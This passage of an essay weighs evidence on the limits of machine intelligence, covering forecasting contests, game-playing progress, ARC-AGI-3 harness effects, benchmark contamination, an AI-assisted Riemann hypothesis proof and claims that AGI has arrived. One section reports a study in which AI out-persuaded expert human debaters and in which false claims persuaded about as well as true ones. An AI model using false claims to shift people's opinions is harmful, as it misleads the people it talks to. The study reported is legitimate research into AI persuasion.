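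But most useful plans don't need such predictions. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. According to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, good pinball players improve largely by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader replied that a capable machine would make plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable, and that it could fall short of omniscience and still be well above human level. Heninger's argument shows that a ceiling exists, but estimating how far it is above us requires other evidence.

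Experiments set a different kind of limit, since thinking faster doesn't speed up cell growth or patients' recovery. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which researchers spend three thinking and seven waiting for trials. If they thought 1,000 times as fast, the drug would take seven years and about a day. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Cindy Cohn of EFF, a digital-rights group, that doctors are held back by what medical research has found so far, not by how fast they compute.

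A better mind could still learn more from each experiment, or make some experiments unnecessary. Over half a century, biologists worked out the shapes of about 200,000 proteins in the laboratory, often spending months or years on each. By 2022, DeepMind's program AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of some 200 million. But its predictions are less certain than measurements, and DeepMind trained it on the laboratory results.

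### The claim that people are already near the limit

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor made the most specific claim about where extra intelligence stops helping in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, where fast calculation helps, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks people are already close to the best possible result, because the events themselves are partly random and most of the remaining error is therefore "irreducible".

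As examples that others could check, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, treats these predictions as false or soon to be false, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

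### Persuasion

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and humans, including expert persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

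| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Those 43 still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

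The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

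So these debaters had not reached the limit of how much a 15-minute typed conversation can change someone's opinion. But the AI's advantage looks like the one in the table of brain and machine parts, since it came from writing more in the same time. When limited to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the debaters. The experiment also doesn't show where the limit is. A later system might gain a great deal by choosing its arguments better, or it might gain little because people stop reading.

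In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier test, in which people could give up £20, because many people donate to charity willingly. The same objection applies here, and participants could give away £1 at most, so Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the prediction about acts against a person's own interests, such as handing savings to a stranger.

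When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Forecasting

The prediction about forecasting has held up less well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup in which people and programs estimate the chances of events over about four months. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI came third. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winning program in less than 150 hours. Metaculus's own forecasters had given a bot about a 15% chance of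 winning that cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

One cup is weak evidence of a lasting lead. Luck plays a large part in a contest with about fifty questions, and only two of the spring's top ten people were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. The cup also didn't match AI against a team of trained people, the opponents Narayanan and Kapoor particularly had in mind. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

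A larger comparison also found AI and human forecasters about level. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, but it warns that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It adds that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-market prices it was shown, so it may have been copying them. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but both objections are fair.

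Even a clear tie would not show that both sides had reached the ceiling. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated chance and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's real chance is q and someone forecasts p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's mistake. If the real chance is 70%, a perfect forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22. The two forecasts look almost equally good, and nearly all of their error seems irreducible.

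But the "real chance" depends on what a forecaster can know. Suppose somebody with a better understanding could divide these events into two kinds, two-thirds with a 95% chance and the rest with a 20% chance. The overall chance is still 70%, but that person's average score would be about 0.085. Most of the apparent randomness was ignorance, and nobody could have discovered this from the first two forecasters' scores.

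Weather forecasts have become more accurate decade after decade, although chaos makes them useless beyond about 15 days. We know roughly where that limit is because meteorologists have equations for the air. Nobody has such equations for elections, so we can't estimate the limit on predicting them in the same way.

The researcher Daniel Reeves thinks forecasters of world events are already close to the best accuracy possible. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that betting markets predicted sports results and box-office revenue only 3–6% more accurately than simple statistical formulas. Alexander replies that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain, because nobody would watch a sport with a predictable winner. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly deal with world affairs, improve on simple guessing by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

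He also made three rough guesses at the limit of forecasting skill, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on human forecasting by as much as earlier advances improved on what came before them, the best possible AI would score 56 or 65. If people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess, it would score 85. When a betting market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, AIs at these three levels would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. Astral Codex Ten calls much of this guesswork, but the estimates show how a machine could be clearly better than every human forecaster and still be unsure about most things.

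The prediction may get a fairer test within a year or two. If AI forecasters do much better than the best human teams, people were not near the limit. If they level off slightly above us, the result will be harder to interpret, because today's systems learn from human writing and follow the same news and markets as human forecasters. They may also be weaker at other kinds of question. Experts who spoke to Alexander for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at judging how one event would change the chances of another, which is what someone choosing between two policies needs to know.

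## What the AI systems built so far add to the argument

Turing had to argue from brains in 1950 because no machine of his day did much that people would call thinking. If a computer now has general intelligence, that argument is no longer needed, since anything engineers have built is both physically possible and feasible. In the same way, nobody needed Moravec's birds to prove that flight was possible once aeroplanes flew. Experts on today's systems disagree about whether any of them has general intelligence. They define it differently, and they trust the tests to different degrees.

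### How long machines took to cross the human range

Games are the easiest place to check Yudkowsky's suggestion that machines will pass quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, because players have ratings. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a beginner has about 800 points and the world champion about 2,800. AI Impacts found that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, and collected similar figures for other games:

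| Game | Where the programs started | Where they got to | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,300 points | world champion | about 40 years |
| Draughts | respectable amateur (1952) | beat the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner | most of the way to the best professionals | about 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | weaker champions | beat the best champion (2011) | 2–3 years |

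The quiz program started near the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, adds that backgammon programs took about twenty years to cross it. She expected general AI to cross it slowly too, because overall ability rises gradually if many separate skills each pass through the range gradually and at different times.

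She gave one reason why it might not be. Doubling a computer's hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 points stronger, but she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300. However, a brain twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above the mean, and nobody knows whether the weak link between brain size and intelligence holds that far out.

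Progress in Go soon proved to depend heavily on the method. When Grace wrote in January 2015, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs after decades of work. Fourteen months later, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than it did in chess. In 2020 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-3 got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right when it had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. About six years later, in November 2026, a mathematician used a language model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. AI Impacts had warned that board games, which supplied most of its examples, might be unusual, and it seems they were.

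Scores on a single test can make the crossing look even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6%, according to the AGI Society. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version. More importantly, most people would score zero on Tier 4, so a program that scores 5% is already ahead of nearly everyone. The fourteen months between the two scores therefore cover only the top of the human range.

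### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched the test in March 2026 and reported that no leading model had reached 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

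The conditions differ in what the model can remember. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the record of a long game so that it can go on using it. The foundation tried both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning:

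| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Using the Standard harness is rather like making a chess player forget her thinking after every move and rely on a notepad. The people who took the test kept their memories, so the higher score comes from conditions closer to theirs. The lower score is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model gets the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including the site's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

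ARC Prize also compared how many actions people and Astra needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could win the games.

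The comparison leaves out everything that happened before the first move, including training. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for a simple query. Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. ARC Prize calculated that the energy a brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. These prices aren't quite comparable, because Astra's is what a company charges, while the brain's covers only energy and far fewer games. Even so, Astra learns new games efficiently but clearly doesn't use energy efficiently.

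### Whether the scores mean what they seem to

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of the mind, reject benchmark scores as evidence against their view. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test made from real bugs and requests in public software projects. An AI model has to write a change that passes the project's own checks, and the best models scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

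The second finding shows contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the test. Landgrebe and Smith compare the scores with those on SWE-bench Pro, which includes software that was never public. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, while similar models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

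The flawed problems are weaker support for their case. Some of the checks rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better. The audit alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

There is evidence of contamination in other tests too. In one study, researchers hid a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could guess the missing answer. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in every setting.

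Companies can also improve a score without improving the model. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and their ratings differ only by chance, the highest rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

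These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old public test. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim to prove more than that. They write that a contaminated test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and they accept that models keep making measurable, though smaller, progress on tests that resist contamination. But they also predict that machines will fail if examiners keep replacing the problems and hold the new ones back from training, because a machine can't cope with sequences of symbols that weren't in its training material.

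ARC-AGI-3 is a partial test of that prediction. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, and Astra's notes show that it worked out each game's rules as it played. It recorded the positions of objects and the order of planned moves in a shorthand it made up. However, the unpublished games resemble the public ones, which companies can practise on. ARC Prize adds that all the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

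### Problems that nobody had solved

Contamination can't explain the solution of a problem whose answer nobody knew. Six weeks after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even whole numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

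Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that such a check can still mislead if the code states the wrong theorem or relies on a hidden assumption. Within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checking programs on the 17 million lines of code. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it doesn't depend on a panel of judges or a secret list of answers.

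It is less clear how much of the achievement is Claude's. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. Anyone can rerun the check, but the account of who did what comes from an Anthropic employee, in the week the company floated on the stock market. Claude had also learned from more than 150 years of published work on the problem, as any mathematician would.

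Other results are harder to assess. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open since the 1970s. In September the company also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids flow. The AGI Society described the solution at the time as still awaiting independent scrutiny. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December three American government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some codes now in use, though the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* describes the weaknesses as previously unknown, which would rule out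 contamination. But the companies have not published the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how important they are or how much of the work the machines did.

We also seldom hear about the problems that machines try and fail to solve. A few reported successes therefore show that a machine can solve such problems, but not how often it would solve one picked at random.

Taken literally, Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is wrong, because the new proof must contain many sequences that were not in anyone's training material. Their wider thesis may still hold, because a proof follows fixed rules, which makes mathematics closer to what they call a logic system than to a complex system such as a conversation or an economy. A program can also practise mathematics with a checker that never makes a mistake, much as Swift practised flying in simulation. No such checker exists for a negotiation or a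 friendship. Their case now depends on how people deal with a changing world, for which nobody has an equally clean test.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Franzen (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing about Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which are also the article's title. Brockman later told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells OpenAI its chips, agreed that AGI had arrived.

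OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the published results don't show that Astra does. The company's own figures include 72.6% on a test of using computers and 41.4% on a test of automating business tasks. These scores are hard to translate into jobs, but they mean Astra left many tasks undone. Benchmark tasks are also clearly described in advance, while in many jobs a large part of the work is figuring out what needs doing.

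Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who have no charter to satisfy, reached Brockman's conclusion in their *Nature* comment months before Astra's release. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence for what they can do, without inspecting their brains, and that we should treat machines the same way. The case is fairly good by Turing's own test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at once. The participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

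Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates the arrival of AGI even earlier, telling Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". A program that predicts the next word of any text has to learn something about everything people write about, and users can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He suggests that mastering language may be enough to make all the other abilities possible. Musser points out that human brains work differently, since people who lose their language to brain damage can often still do mathematics and play chess.

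ARC Prize, whose test OpenAI had just cited, declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its test is a set of small games that covers very few skills. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Some would need a robot, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For another test, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and counted success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also pointed out that an internal OpenAI model had produced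 the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra does not necessarily have all the abilities shown by several systems combined.

Hassabis thinks important abilities are still missing. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the gaps he described in April: today's models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, perform inconsistently, and make basic logical mistakes despite solving hard problems. He nevertheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, although in December 2025 he thought it might take five to ten years. Hassabis, Brockman and Huang all run companies that gain from excitement about AI, so their dates deserve some caution.

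The first two gaps on his list fit the other evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of what it could carry over from one moment to the next. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning during a game, which is different from getting better at a job over several years.

Few people would say that Henry Molaison lost his general intelligence when he lost the ability to form new lasting memories, but he could not have trained as a lawyer afterwards. By the definition used here, which includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, present systems have a good deal of general intelligence but not yet the whole human range. Someone who cares mainly about breadth of reasoning could fairly say that AGI is here, though someone who wants a machine that can learn a new profession could fairly disagree.

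Newer models have not settled the question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in a ranking that combines many tests. OpenAI's cheaper new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched September's Astra for about 15% of the cost per task. But the blogger thezvi found in *AI #197* that the new Astra had become more intelligent yet less useful in many ways, an unevenness that would look very odd in a person.

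### What success and failure would settle

Computers already play chess and hold conversations, and they have helped find a proof that had escaped every mathematician, so we no longer need an argument from brains to show that machines can do these things. The proof also reduces the need for the variation argument, since it is direct evidence that a person with a machine can go beyond the ablest people at one kind of work.

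The new proof makes Penrose's conclusion harder to believe, though it doesn't refute his argument from mathematics. If mathematical discovery depended on an uncomputable process in the brain, we would expect ordinary computers to be poor at it.

The AGI Society's point about combining abilities matters more for the claim about Astra than for whether human-level general intelligence is possible. If one program can prove theorems and another can control a robot, an engineer can usually connect them, and language models already use other programs. Whether the combination would work well is an engineering question.

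Brains remain the best evidence that machines could have the abilities they still lack. People keep learning for decades from modest experience, using about 20 watts. No computer has done that, so the argument that one could do so still depends on the fact that brains do. But the argument has to cover fewer abilities now that machines can reason about unfamiliar games and new mathematics. Critics have to explain why such a machine could never also keep learning from the work it does.

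A machine's failure is harder to learn from than its success, because the fault may lie in the method, the training, the amount of computing or the way someone connected the machine to the test. OpenAI describes an ARC-AGI-3 game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once engineers let it keep its reasoning and condense its record. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the leaderboard that Sol couldn't learn the game, let alone that machines in general couldn't.

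If language models never become able to keep learning, that would show a limit of language models, not of machines in general. If many different methods all stalled for decades despite ample money, we would have some reason to doubt that people could build a human-level machine in that period, but very little reason to think that physics forbids one. For example, researchers have failed for forty years to emulate a worm with 300 neurons, but this doesn't show that what the worm does is physically impossible, since the worm is itself a physical system.
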